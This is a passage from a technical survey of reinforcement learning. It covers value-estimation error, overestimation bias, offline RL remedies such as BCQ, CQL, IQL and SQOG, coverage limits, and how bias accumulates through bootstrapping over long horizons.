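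$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in state $s$. The gain is the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states and actions of the new policy and multiplied by the effective length of the task, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The proof uses a cancellation like the one in GAE. If we follow the new policy through an episode and add up the discounted one-step errors, computed with the old policy's true values, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the episode's return minus $V^\pi(s_0)$. The average of this difference is the new policy's gain, and each one-step error averages to an advantage. At the fork, a policy that goes right nine times in ten gains $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times (-0.4) = 0.32$ over one that goes each way equally often. This matches the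 rise in value from 1.40 to 1.72.

The agent estimates advantages from data that the old policy gathered, but the lemma averages them over the states that the new policy visits. Suppose the old policy enters the second room once in 100 episodes and the new one enters it 90 times. Decisions in that room now count 90 times as much toward the return, although the critic was trained on very little data from it.

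In a 50-state chain described by Kakade and Langford, two of the three actions lead away from the goal, and a policy that picks actions at random takes about $10^{15}$ steps to reach it. Until then, the policy's estimated gradient is zero, which is close to the true gradient in size but does not show which way to change the policy. In their second example, which has two states, learning in one state cut the time spent in the other from 20% to about one part in ten million, so learning in that other state almost stopped.

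Their remedy is to change the policy gradually. If the new policy follows the old one with probability $1-\alpha$ and an improved one with probability $\alpha$, the gain is, to first order in $\alpha$, the advantage averaged over the *old* policy's states. The penalty for the mismatch in states grows only as $\alpha^2$. This result motivated trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO's clipping is a simpler version of the same idea, but it is not a strict limit. On the Hopper robot, Wang and colleagues found that standard PPO regularly exceeded its 20% range, yet scored higher than a version that made a single pass over each batch and stayed within the range.

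The lemma compares two policies in the same environment. On a new level, the true advantages may change along with the states. An estimate may then fail because the critic had too little data about such states, or because it learned a value that was correct on the training levels but is wrong on the new one. More data from the training levels can help only with the first problem.

### What a greedy policy can lose

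The lemma also bounds the loss when an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. Let $Q^*$ be the action values of the best possible policy, and suppose the estimate $\hat Q$ is within $\epsilon$ of $Q^*$ for every state and action. Suppose the best action in some state is $a^*$, but the agent picks $\hat a$ because its estimated value is at least as high. The estimate can be too low by at most $\epsilon$ for $a^*$ and too high by at most $\epsilon$ for $\hat a$, so the true value of $\hat a$ is at most $2\epsilon$ below that of $a^*$.

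Now apply the lemma with the best policy as the old one and the greedy policy $\hat\pi$ as the new one. The total loss is the average shortfall per decision times $1/(1-\gamma)$:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\hat\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994) slightly tightened an earlier bound by Dimitri Bertsekas and extended it to Q-learning. If value errors are small everywhere, the bound guarantees that they cannot produce arbitrarily bad behaviour.

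Suppose two actions have true values of 1.0 and 0.9. If the critic overestimates both by 5, the estimates are 6.0 and 5.9, and the agent still picks the better action. If the critic instead underestimates the first by 0.1 and overestimates the second by 0.1, the estimates are 0.9 and 1.0, and the agent picks the worse action even though each error is 50 times smaller.

Losses can also add up when an agent repeats the same mistake. For example, an endless task could have one state, a discount of 0.99, and two actions with rewards of 0.01 and −0.09. Always taking the first action is worth 1.0, and taking the second once before returning to the first is worth 0.9, so the two action values are the same as before. An agent with the opposite errors takes the second action forever and gets a return of −9. It loses 10 because of value errors of only 0.1. The bound allows a loss of 20 here. For the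 shared error of 5, it allows a loss of 1,000, although the actual loss is zero.

### From worst-case error to coverage

Training can't keep the error small everywhere. It reduces the average error over the training data, so a useful bound has to start from that average. The greedy argument needs accurate estimates only in the states that the greedy policy visits, and there only for the best action and the chosen one. With $\Delta = \hat Q - Q^*$ for the error,

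$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s \sim d^{\hat\pi}}\big[|\Delta(s,a^*)| + |\Delta(s,\hat a)|\big].$$

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of each state and action in the training data, and $\nu(s,a)$ its share in use. The density ratio $\nu/\mu$ is the factor by which a situation becomes more common after training. Reweighting the training average by this ratio gives the average error in use:

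$$\mathbb E_\nu|\Delta| = \mathbb E_\mu\Big[\frac{\nu}{\mu}\,|\Delta|\Big] \le C\,\mathbb E_\mu|\Delta|, \qquad C = \max_{s,a} \frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

If the coverage coefficient $C$ is large enough to hold for both the best actions and the chosen actions in the states that the greedy policy visits, the loss is at most $2C/(1-\gamma)$ times the average training error.

For example, suppose a critic is wrong by 1.0 in states that make up 1% of its training data and exactly right in all others. Its average training error is 0.01. If those states make up half of what the agent encounters after deployment, the density ratio there is 50 and the average error rises to 0.5, although the critic has not changed. As before, this reduces reward only if the errors change the order of the actions.

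$C$ depends on which policy the agent will follow. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes all-policy coverage, where a single finite $C$ must work for every possible policy, from single-policy coverage, where it need only work for one, such as the best policy. All-policy coverage is rarely practical. In Go, almost every position is reachable under some policy, so even uniform data would give a $C$ that grows with the number of positions. Single-policy coverage is easier to achieve, but the greedy bound also needs coverage of the actions that the agent wrongly prefers, and picking the highest of many noisy estimates makes the agent more likely to choose poorly covered actions.

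Even all-policy coverage doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can make the average error small. Che lists a case in which the data cover every policy and the model can represent every policy's values, yet no algorithm can solve all such tasks with a reasonable amount of data. The tasks become solvable if the data consist of complete episodes instead of isolated steps.

The coefficient can be too pessimistic about new environments. If $\mu$ never includes a particular screen image, $C$ is infinite, yet the CoinRun agents in the previous section solved about 96% of new levels after training on 4,000. A network can apply what it has learned to a new image that has familiar features. For models that are linear in their features, Che gives a corresponding condition called feature coverage, which requires the training data to vary in every direction of the feature space.

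The density ratio can also be too optimistic about coverage if the state description leaves something out. A robot whose motors are wired in reverse may receive the same camera images as before, equally often. The density ratio over images is then 1, but the correct action values are swapped. Only a state description that includes the wiring would reveal the lack of coverage.

### How accurate are trained critics?

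These results don't show how large the errors of real critics are. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared the value estimates of trained agents' critics with the true values of the agents' policies. The critics fitted their training targets well, but on held-out data they missed the true values by about 50%. A critic can fit its targets and still miss the true values because the targets are bootstrapped.

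Using these critics as baselines reduced the variance of the gradient compared with no baseline, but a baseline fitted to the true values reduced it much more. With 2,000 samples per update, the benefit of the learned critic was small. Tucker and colleagues had found a similar gap on the humanoid robot, where learned baselines left much more variance than exact ones. They traced part of the problem to time limits, which many of the tasks have but most critics ignored. Building the time limit into the critic improved the agents' performance.

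A critic's value estimates can be off by 50% without the agent losing 50% of its return. If most of the error is shared by the states the agent is choosing among, it adds noise but little bias, which may be why agents with such inaccurate critics still learn. The average error can't show whether the error is shared in this way or makes the critic rank the next states wrongly.

A more direct test is to improve the critic and see whether the agent also improves. Wang and colleagues did this in the basic policy gradient method by raising the number of critic updates per batch without changing the policy updates. With 50 or more critic updates, the critic's error at the start of episodes settled around zero. The method then matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on the other two, Ant and Humanoid.

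This is better evidence that accurate critics matter than a correlation would be, but the comparison with PPO is less secure, because PPO did much better on Ant and Humanoid with larger minibatches and fewer passes over the data than its default settings. The error measurements are also flawed. The group turned off the policy's random exploration when it measured returns, but the critic had learned the values of a policy that explores. The measurements also covered only the start of each episode, so they don't measure the critic's accuracy in states that the agent reaches later.

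In small environments, researchers can calculate values exactly. *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) compares agents that use an exact critic with agents that make 8, 16, 32 or 64 critic updates for each policy update, with learning rates tuned for each setting. More critic updates consistently brought performance closer to that of the agents with the exact critic, but agents that made only 8 often still performed much worse.

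*Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) reports that trained critics matched simulated returns well overall on a set of continuous control problems. In the same experiments, the actor's actions were much closer to optimal on one problem than on another, yet its value was further from optimal on the first.

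## Why are actions missing from the data overvalued?

An offline agent overvalues actions missing from the data because it picks the highest of several noisy estimates and because its network can extrapolate badly to actions it has never seen. The agent can't try the actions it overvalues, so it never corrects their values.

### How a maximum turns noise into bias

*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) showed that errors that average zero can still push Q-learning's targets upwards. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates, which Q-learning uses in its target, has an expected value of about 1.54. It falls below 0 only if all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1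 in 1,024.

Q-learning passes this error backwards, because its target contains the maximum. Imagine a chain of such states in which all rewards are zero and each estimate equals its target plus a fresh error of the same kind. If $b_k$ is the average error of the highest estimate in the $k$th state from the end, then

$$b_1 = 1.54, \qquad b_{k+1} = 1.54 + \gamma b_k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is 14.7 in the tenth state from the end. In a very long chain, the error approaches $1.54/(1-\gamma)$, or 154, although every true value is 0.

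The bias depends on how close the actions are in value. Thrun and Schwartz assumed errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. With $n$ equally good actions, the target is then too high by $\gamma\epsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. If the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than $2\epsilon$, the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in board games with few good moves.

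This bias does harm because it varies from state to state instead of affecting all actions equally. In a task that gives a reward of 1 at a distant goal, neighbouring states differ only slightly in value, so a small overestimate can make a step away from the goal look like progress. For a 60-step path with five actions per state, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning is expected to fail once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.0094. In their tests with a simulated robot, one type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

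Overestimation can change an agent's behaviour. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) describes a Q-learning agent playing roulette, with a choice of 170 bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, or walking away. After 100,000 updates of every action, the agent valued each bet at between \$22.63 and \$22.67. The errors hardly differed between bets, but walking away ends the episode and is worth exactly 0, so an agent acting on these values would gamble forever.

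### Separating the choice from the evaluation

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, trains two value functions on separate samples. One selects the next action and the other evaluates it:

$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big).$$

The two functions swap roles at random. In the example with ten worthless actions, $Q_1$ still selects an action whose value it overestimates, but $Q_2$'s error for that action is independent and averages zero, so the bias disappears.

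When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning can underestimate the maximum value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, with the same unit-normal errors. $Q_1$ ranks the worse action higher about 24% of the time, so the expected estimate is 0.76, below the true maximum of 1. A single estimator would give 1.20.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found that the deep Q-network greatly overestimated action values on some Atari games, and they adapted double Q-learning to neural networks. Double DQN trains only one network, which selects the action. An older copy of the network, already kept for computing stable targets, evaluates that action. The copy has many of the same errors as the current network. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias in the ten-action example is $1.54\rho$, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves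 a bias of 1.39.

*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trains two value functions and uses each to evaluate the other's choices. This method reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and outperformed it on 47 of 57 Atari games. The two functions share every layer except the last, so their errors are probably still correlated.

Actor-critic methods overestimate too, because the actor learns to prefer actions that the critic rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that the Double DQN approach did not work there and trained a pair of critics instead. Their algorithm, TD3, uses the lower of the two estimates in its targets. Che rewrites this minimum as

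$$\min(Q_1,Q_2) = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2},$$

which is the average estimate minus a penalty for disagreement.

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates replaces overestimation with some underestimation. If the action is the one that the first critic rates highest among the ten worthless actions, and the two critics' errors are independent, the expected minimum is −0.05, close to the true value of zero. With only one action available, there is no upward bias to offset, and the expected minimum is −0.56. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) identifies this underestimation as a weakness of TD3. The minimum also gives little protection if both critics make the same error, which can easily happen with an action that neither was trained on.

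### Extrapolation error

Errors from noise shrink as an agent collects more data about an action. When an action is missing from the dataset, its value estimate depends on how the network extrapolates from other actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

Suppose a recorded step leads into a room and gives no immediate reward. The dataset contains one action in that room, stopping, which is worth 1. It has no example of jumping, which is worth 0, but the network happens to output 3 for it. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the target for the recorded step should be 0.99, but Q-learning takes the maximum over both actions and gets 2.97. The network then learns this wrong value for a step that the data cover well, and the error spreads to the step before. Further training fits the wrong target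 more closely. Collecting more data from the same policy doesn't help if that policy never jumps.

Fujimoto and colleagues describe two further causes. When an action's outcome is random, the dataset may hold too few examples to reflect the true odds of each next state. Training also gives most weight to the situations most common in the data, so the fit can be poor for actions that are rare there but common under the new policy.

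They tested these ideas on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, an actor-critic method whose actor learns to output the action with the highest estimated value. One DDPG agent gathered data and a second learned from the data without acting. There were three datasets:

- everything the first agent experienced in a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions;
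- the growing record of an agent in training, from which both agents learned at the same time;
- a million steps from an expert that had finished training.

In all three cases the second agent did much worse than the agent that gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The gap appeared in every trial with the shared record, although both agents used the same algorithm and data. The expert's data contained little evidence about how bad other actions were, so the critic overrated actions that the expert would not have taken, and the second agent soon began to take them.

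The problem also appears when there are only a few discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained several algorithms on Atari data from a single policy. Existing algorithms generally did worse than the policy that gathered the data, and the best performers had stable value estimates.

### Two learners and one stream of data

These results suggest that bootstrapping spreads the errors, but they don't show whether an agent would do well without it. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested this with a method called tandem learning. An active agent plays a game and learns from its experience. A passive agent has the same design but different initial weights, and trains on the same batches in the same order. It acts only when the researchers measure its score.

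Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents assigned the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average. Their values were similar for the actions that the active agent usually took and less similar for the others. The passive network strongly overestimated some values in about 12 of the 57 games.

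To test the role of bootstrapping, the group computed the passive agent's targets with the active agent's network. The passive agent then no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but except in the easiest games, its scores improved only slightly. In the harder games, bootstrapping therefore explained much of the overestimation but little of the lost performance.

The next experiment removed the difference in initial weights. The researchers copied a trained agent, froze the original and let it continue to play, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy started with a good policy and learned from that policy's experience, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when they replaced Q-learning with SARSA, which uses the action actually taken next instead of the one with the highest estimated value, and when they trained the network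 directly on observed returns.

A network trained on observed returns, with no bootstrapping or maximum in the target, predicted the returns of the usual actions well but made large errors on rare ones. The agent still picked the action with the highest estimate when it played, so occasional overestimates were enough to ruin its policy.

Several experiments support this account. The passive agent did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions. Randomness in the game made little difference, because it adds no new actions to the data. When the passive agent generated 10% to 20% of its own training data, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so undertraining didn't cause the gap.

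On simple control tasks, wider networks had smaller gaps and deeper networks had larger ones. In the Atari games, the passive agent matched the active one when it trained only its last layer and shared the rest with the active network. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main problem is over-generalisation, in which a flexible network trained on narrow data wrongly extends values from common actions to rare ones. Most of their detailed tests used four games and a memory of the latest million steps, so the relative importance of over-generalisation could differ with broader data. Memories of up to four million steps slowed the passive agent's decline but didn't prevent it.

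### Staying near the data

*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the remedies for overvaluation into three groups: methods that keep the policy near the data, methods that lower the values of unsupported actions, and methods that learn values only from actions in the dataset.

Batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, belongs to the first family. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced it along with their experiments. With a small number of states and actions, BCQ simply restricts the maximum to recorded actions:

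$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal D} Q(s',a').$$

They prove that if the environment is deterministic and the data consist of complete episodes, this method does at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that gathered the data. It can do better by joining good parts of different episodes.

With continuous actions, an exact match to a recorded action is unlikely, so BCQ trains a second network to generate actions like those in the dataset. It samples $n$ of them, adjusts each by at most $\Phi$ and takes the one with the highest $Q$. BCQ reduces to imitation with one sample and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning with many samples and unlimited adjustment. It matched or beat the data-gathering policy in every task the group tested, including one where 30% of the recorded actions were random and the rest were noisy.

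A simpler method, TD3+BC, adds a penalty to the actor's objective. In the form given by Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, the actor minimises

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s}\big[\bar Q(s,\pi(s))\big] + \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\frac{\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2}{n_a}\right],$$

where $\bar Q$ is the critic's value on a normalised scale and $n_a$ is the number of action dimensions. A larger $\alpha$ gives the critic more influence and the data less.

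Choi and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on nine robot datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The average score was 66.6 for settings up to 3, 41.9 for settings between 3 and 20, and 19.3 for settings between 20 and 80. Giving an offline critic more influence therefore lowered scores substantially beyond a certain point.

### Lowering unsupported values

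Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, changes the critic instead of restricting the actor. Let $\kappa(a \mid s)$ be a distribution of actions that the critic may overrate, such as those the current policy prefers, and let $y$ be the usual bootstrapped target. In the form that Che gives, CQL minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\kappa}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

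The first term pushes values down and the second pulls the values of recorded actions back towards their targets. If a table stores each value separately, and $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the recorded actions in state $s$, then setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\,\frac{\kappa(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\kappa$ gives an action a probability of 0.5. If the action makes up half of the data, CQL lowers its value by 0.1. If it makes up 1% of the data, CQL lowers its value by 5. If it never appears in the data, nothing in the objective stops its value from falling, although in a neural network the values of similar recorded actions limit the fall to some extent. A common variant subtracts the average value of the recorded actions from the first term, which changes the ratio to $\kappa/\beta - 1$ and removes the penalty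 when $\kappa$ and $\beta$ match.

CQL does not need a rule for which actions count as missing, but it can lower the value of a good action that is rare in the data. The ranking of actions then depends on $\alpha$ as well as on the rewards.

### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids evaluating missing actions while it learns values. It trains $Q(s,a)$ on the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, and trains $V$ on the values of recorded actions by minimising

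$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf 1\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if $Q$ is below $V$ and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary averaging. A higher $\tau$ gives more weight to actions that are better than $V$. If a dataset contains two equally common actions worth 0 and 1, then $V$ is 0.5 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action, without a search over all possible actions.

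IQL then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by $e^{hA(s,a)}$, where $A$ is the estimated advantage and $h$ sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. In the same example, with $h = 3$, the better action gets about 20 times the weight of the worse one, so the policy chooses it about 95% of the time.

The critic is still unreliable for missing actions, so performance depends on how the policy uses it. Choi and colleagues trained IQL critics and compared this weighted imitation with a policy trained to maximise the critic's values, with a penalty for leaving the data. On two expert datasets, at the same nominal setting, weighted imitation kept a high return and the other method failed. The comparison isn't clean, because the same setting may let the two policies move away from the data by different amounts. Even so, the failure shows that careful value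 learning did not make the critic safe for a policy to maximise.

### The case for milder pessimism

All these methods can be too conservative. The best action may be missing from the data because the data-gathering policy seldom took it, and a method that rejects every unfamiliar action will never find it. Yao and colleagues call this the over-constraint problem. They trained TD3+BC on a million steps from a pendulum task with a one-dimensional action and compared its value estimates with actual returns in two common states. In one state the best actions lay in a gap between recorded actions, and in the other they lay just beyond the recorded range. The estimates were poor in both regions.

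Their method, SQOG, adds a term to the critic's loss that pulls the value of a slightly altered action towards the value of the recorded action beside it:

$$w\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a+\eta)-\bar Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise, $w$ is a weight, and $\bar Q$ is the critic's current value, held fixed in this term. An unfamiliar action close to one in the data therefore gets a similar value, instead of an arbitrary or heavily lowered one.

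Across 12 D4RL robot datasets, SQOG averaged 70.7, compared with 61.8 for CQL, 59.9 for IQL and 58.2 for TD3+BC. On one Hopper dataset, SQOG scored 100.6 and TD3+BC scored 59.3. But on a Hopper dataset of random actions, SQOG scored 15.6, while MCQ, another mildly pessimistic method, scored 31.0. SQOG also keeps TD3+BC's penalty on the actor and the minimum of two critics, so the results support making pessimism milder rather than removing it.

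The method relies on similar actions having similar values. Yao and colleagues support this with a proof that a continuous value function cannot jump between nearby points in the region around the data. But the proof doesn't establish how near the points must be, and a small change in steering can have a large effect near the edge of a cliff. The noise in their tests could reach 0.5 in either direction, which is a large change if actions range from −1 to 1.

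Choi and colleagues relaxed the constraint another way, by training a chain of four actors, with the first tied to the data and each later one tied to the actor before it. In the middle range of settings, where TD3+BC averaged 41.9, the last actor in the chain averaged 79.9. Tying all the later actors to the first worked about as well on average, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on tying each actor to the one before it. It may come from using different actors for different jobs. The first actor stays close to the data and supplies the actions in the critic's targets, while the last can move further from the data without its actions being used in those targets.

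### What coverage can and cannot guarantee

Better algorithms can't fully make up for missing data. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* for a setting that looks favourable. Each state-action pair has $d$ known features, every policy's value function is an exact linear function of them, and the data cover every direction of the feature space as evenly as possible. Under these conditions, ordinary regression needs only a modest amount of data for one-step problems, but for episodes of $H$ steps any algorithm may need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

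The proof uses a task in which each time step has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state, which is missing from the data. The special state's features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, so linearity makes its value $\sqrt{d/2}$ times theirs. One of the two actions in each ordinary state leads to the special state at the next step. To evaluate that action, an algorithm must estimate the special state's value from the ordinary states at the same step as the special state, which multiplies any error by $\sqrt{d/2}$. Repeating this estimate at the previous step multiplies the error again.

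With $d = 8$, the error doubles at every step, so over 20 steps it grows by a factor of about a million. The only relevant evidence in the data is the reward at the last step, which is randomly +1 or −1 and has a mean of either 0 or about one millionth. The policy's value from the start is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of $4^{20}$ samples, or about a trillion, although the task has only 100 states and two actions.

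Because the policy is fixed, maximisation doesn't cause this difficulty. Standard regression gives an unbiased estimate here, but with enormous variance. Lowering the values of unsupported actions could stop an agent from choosing them, but it would not reveal what they are worth.

Wang and colleagues give two conditions that rule out such cases. The first is that the shift between the data and the evaluated policy is small at every step. Their error bound multiplies the shifts together, so even a factor of 1.1 per step grows to about 13,800 over 100 steps. The second is completeness, which means that the bootstrapped target computed from any linear value function is also linear. Adding features doesn't guarantee completeness, because the model must also be able to represent the target of every function that the new features add.

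If the data cover only one good policy, pessimism can still give a useful guarantee. Che describes a version that subtracts an uncertainty penalty roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times that state and action appear together in the dataset. In environments whose rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, the learned policy's shortfall relative to the covered policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. The guarantee does not extend to better policies that the data don't cover.

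The problem is much easier for an agent that can act. Wang and colleagues note that, under the same linear assumptions, such an agent needs only polynomially many samples to find a good policy if it can compute its targets from fresh rollouts.

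## Why do errors grow when estimates are trained on other estimates?

When one value estimate supplies the training target for another, its error carries over. In a long task this can happen hundreds of times between the final reward and the first decision, so small errors can add up to a large one. This way of training, called bootstrapping, also affects how a network generalises from one state to another, which can make an agent perform worse on new levels even if its values on the training levels are accurate.

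### How bias builds up along a chain

The previous section showed how the bias from Q-learning's maximum grows along a chain of targets. Other errors can grow in the same way, for example when a network can't fit the values exactly or an out-of-date copy supplies the targets. If every estimate ends up too high by $b$ relative to its target, the value error $H$ steps from the end is

$$e_H = b\,\big(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\big).$$

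With $b = 0.1$, 512 steps and no discounting, the first state's value is too high by 51.2, although no estimate is more than 0.1 away from its target. If the errors were instead independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, they would partly cancel, and the total error would typically be about 2.3. Long tasks are therefore much more sensitive to errors that share a sign than to independent errors that average zero.

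Discounting limits the total error, but it also shrinks distant rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 500 steps away is given less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. In the blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park suggests that accumulating bias is the main reason researchers almost never set $\gamma$ above 0.999.

An $n$-step target shortens the chain by using $n$ observed rewards before it turns to an estimate:

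$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a').$$

With $n = 64$, the 512-step chain has only 8 links. If each link still adds 0.1, the error at the start falls from 51.2 to 0.8, but doubling the length of the task still doubles the error. Park also says in the post that $n$-step targets reduce the problem by a constant factor but don't remove it.

Targets that sum $n$ steps of reward also have two drawbacks. The first is variance. If every reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of 64 rewards has a standard deviation of 8. The second is that the target depends on the actions chosen by the policy that gathered the data. Suppose a recorded robot walks up to a door and then wanders for 20 steps before going through. With a 20-step target, the wandering lowers the estimated value of the step that reached the door. A 1-step target can combine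 that step with a better continuation from elsewhere in the data. PPO largely avoids this second problem because it gathers fresh data with its current policy.

### A test with a combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors build up in an environment where the true values are known. The environment, called a "combination lock", has $H$ states in a fixed random order and two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of $-1$ until the agent reaches the goal, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left.

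The group trained deep Q-networks with 1-step and 64-step targets on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. As the locks grew longer, the success rate of 1-step learning fell faster than that of 64-step learning. The two methods had similar TD errors (the gap between an estimate and its bootstrapped target), but 1-step learning had much larger errors against the true values. These errors grew with distance from the goal, as the chain calculation predicts. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network helped little or not at all.

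Each method had a dataset that suited it. The data for 1-step learning covered every state and action equally often, while the data for 64-step learning consisted of runs of 64 correct actions or 64 wrong ones. Ordinary data would rarely suit either method this well. An agent choosing at random would soon try both actions in the early states, but it would produce 64 correct actions in a row only about once in $2\times10^{19}$ attempts.

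The runs of wrong actions also make the choice easier. In the first state, the true values of the two actions differ by only 1, because a wrong action wastes one step. A run of 64 wrong actions wastes 64 steps, so the 64-step targets differ by 64. This wider gap may explain some of the improvement in success rate. The 1-step errors grow with distance from the goal, which is better evidence that bias accumulates.

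### Four hard tasks and a billion transitions

Park and colleagues then tried four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes to target positions. In two others, it presses buttons to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out with 20 and 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The data came from scripted robots that moved randomly, without regard to the test goals. Each task had up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times as many as a typical offline dataset.

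The group removed distribution shift on purpose. They gave the agents exact descriptions of the state and the goal instead of images, and dropped some test goals that might have required generalisation beyond the data. The agents learned offline, so exploration played no part either. This setup tests whether agents can work out long sequences of decisions from plentiful, relevant data. Unfamiliar test environments therefore can't explain a failure here, but the study also doesn't measure how much accumulated errors matter in such environments.

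To check that the data were good enough, the group ran the same scripts on versions with fewer objects, and standard methods generally learned those versions well. This evidence is indirect because eight cubes can be arranged in far more ways than two, so a billion steps may cover the arrangements less thoroughly.

None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks. The methods were imitation of the recorded actions, IQL, contrastive RL (which learns values without bootstrapping) and SAC+BC, an actor-critic method with a penalty for leaving the data. All four scored zero on the eight cubes, and with a billion steps none exceeded 19% on either puzzle. On the 20-button puzzle, IQL scored 20% with 10 million steps and 19% with a billion. Both times, it almost always reached one of the five test goals and never reached the other four.

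Larger models didn't solve the problem. The group trained SAC+BC networks with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual number, which took eight days. Some scores improved, but the networks did not master the tasks, and on some tasks performance stalled or fell as the networks grew. Ensembles of ten critics made almost no difference. Larger batches, weight decay and five times as much training each helped in the maze but not on the other three tasks.

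### What shorter horizons recovered

With the same network size, SAC+BC did much better on three of the tasks when it used 25-step or 50-step targets. The group also tested hierarchical methods, in which one policy proposes a nearby subgoal and another chooses the actions to reach it. Their method, SHARSA, samples 32 subgoals like those in the data, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates the recorded actions that lead there. It also uses $n$-step targets for the values, so it shortens the chain for both the value function and the policy. The table gives success rates in per cent.

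| Task | Recorded steps | SAC+BC | SAC+BC, $n$-step | Hierarchical imitation | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 |
| 20-button puzzle | 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 5 | 96 |
| 24-button puzzle | 1 billion | 16 | 36 | 4 | 71 |
| Humanoid maze | 100 million | 36 | 91 | 27 | 53 |

On the puzzles and in the maze, longer targets recovered much of the lost performance, which fits the account of accumulating bias. The cube results need another explanation, because $n$-step targets achieved nothing there, while hierarchical imitation, which has no value function, reached 27%. The best action for a distant goal can depend on the whole layout of the task. A policy may fail to learn this dependence even from perfect values, but subgoals make it easier to learn.

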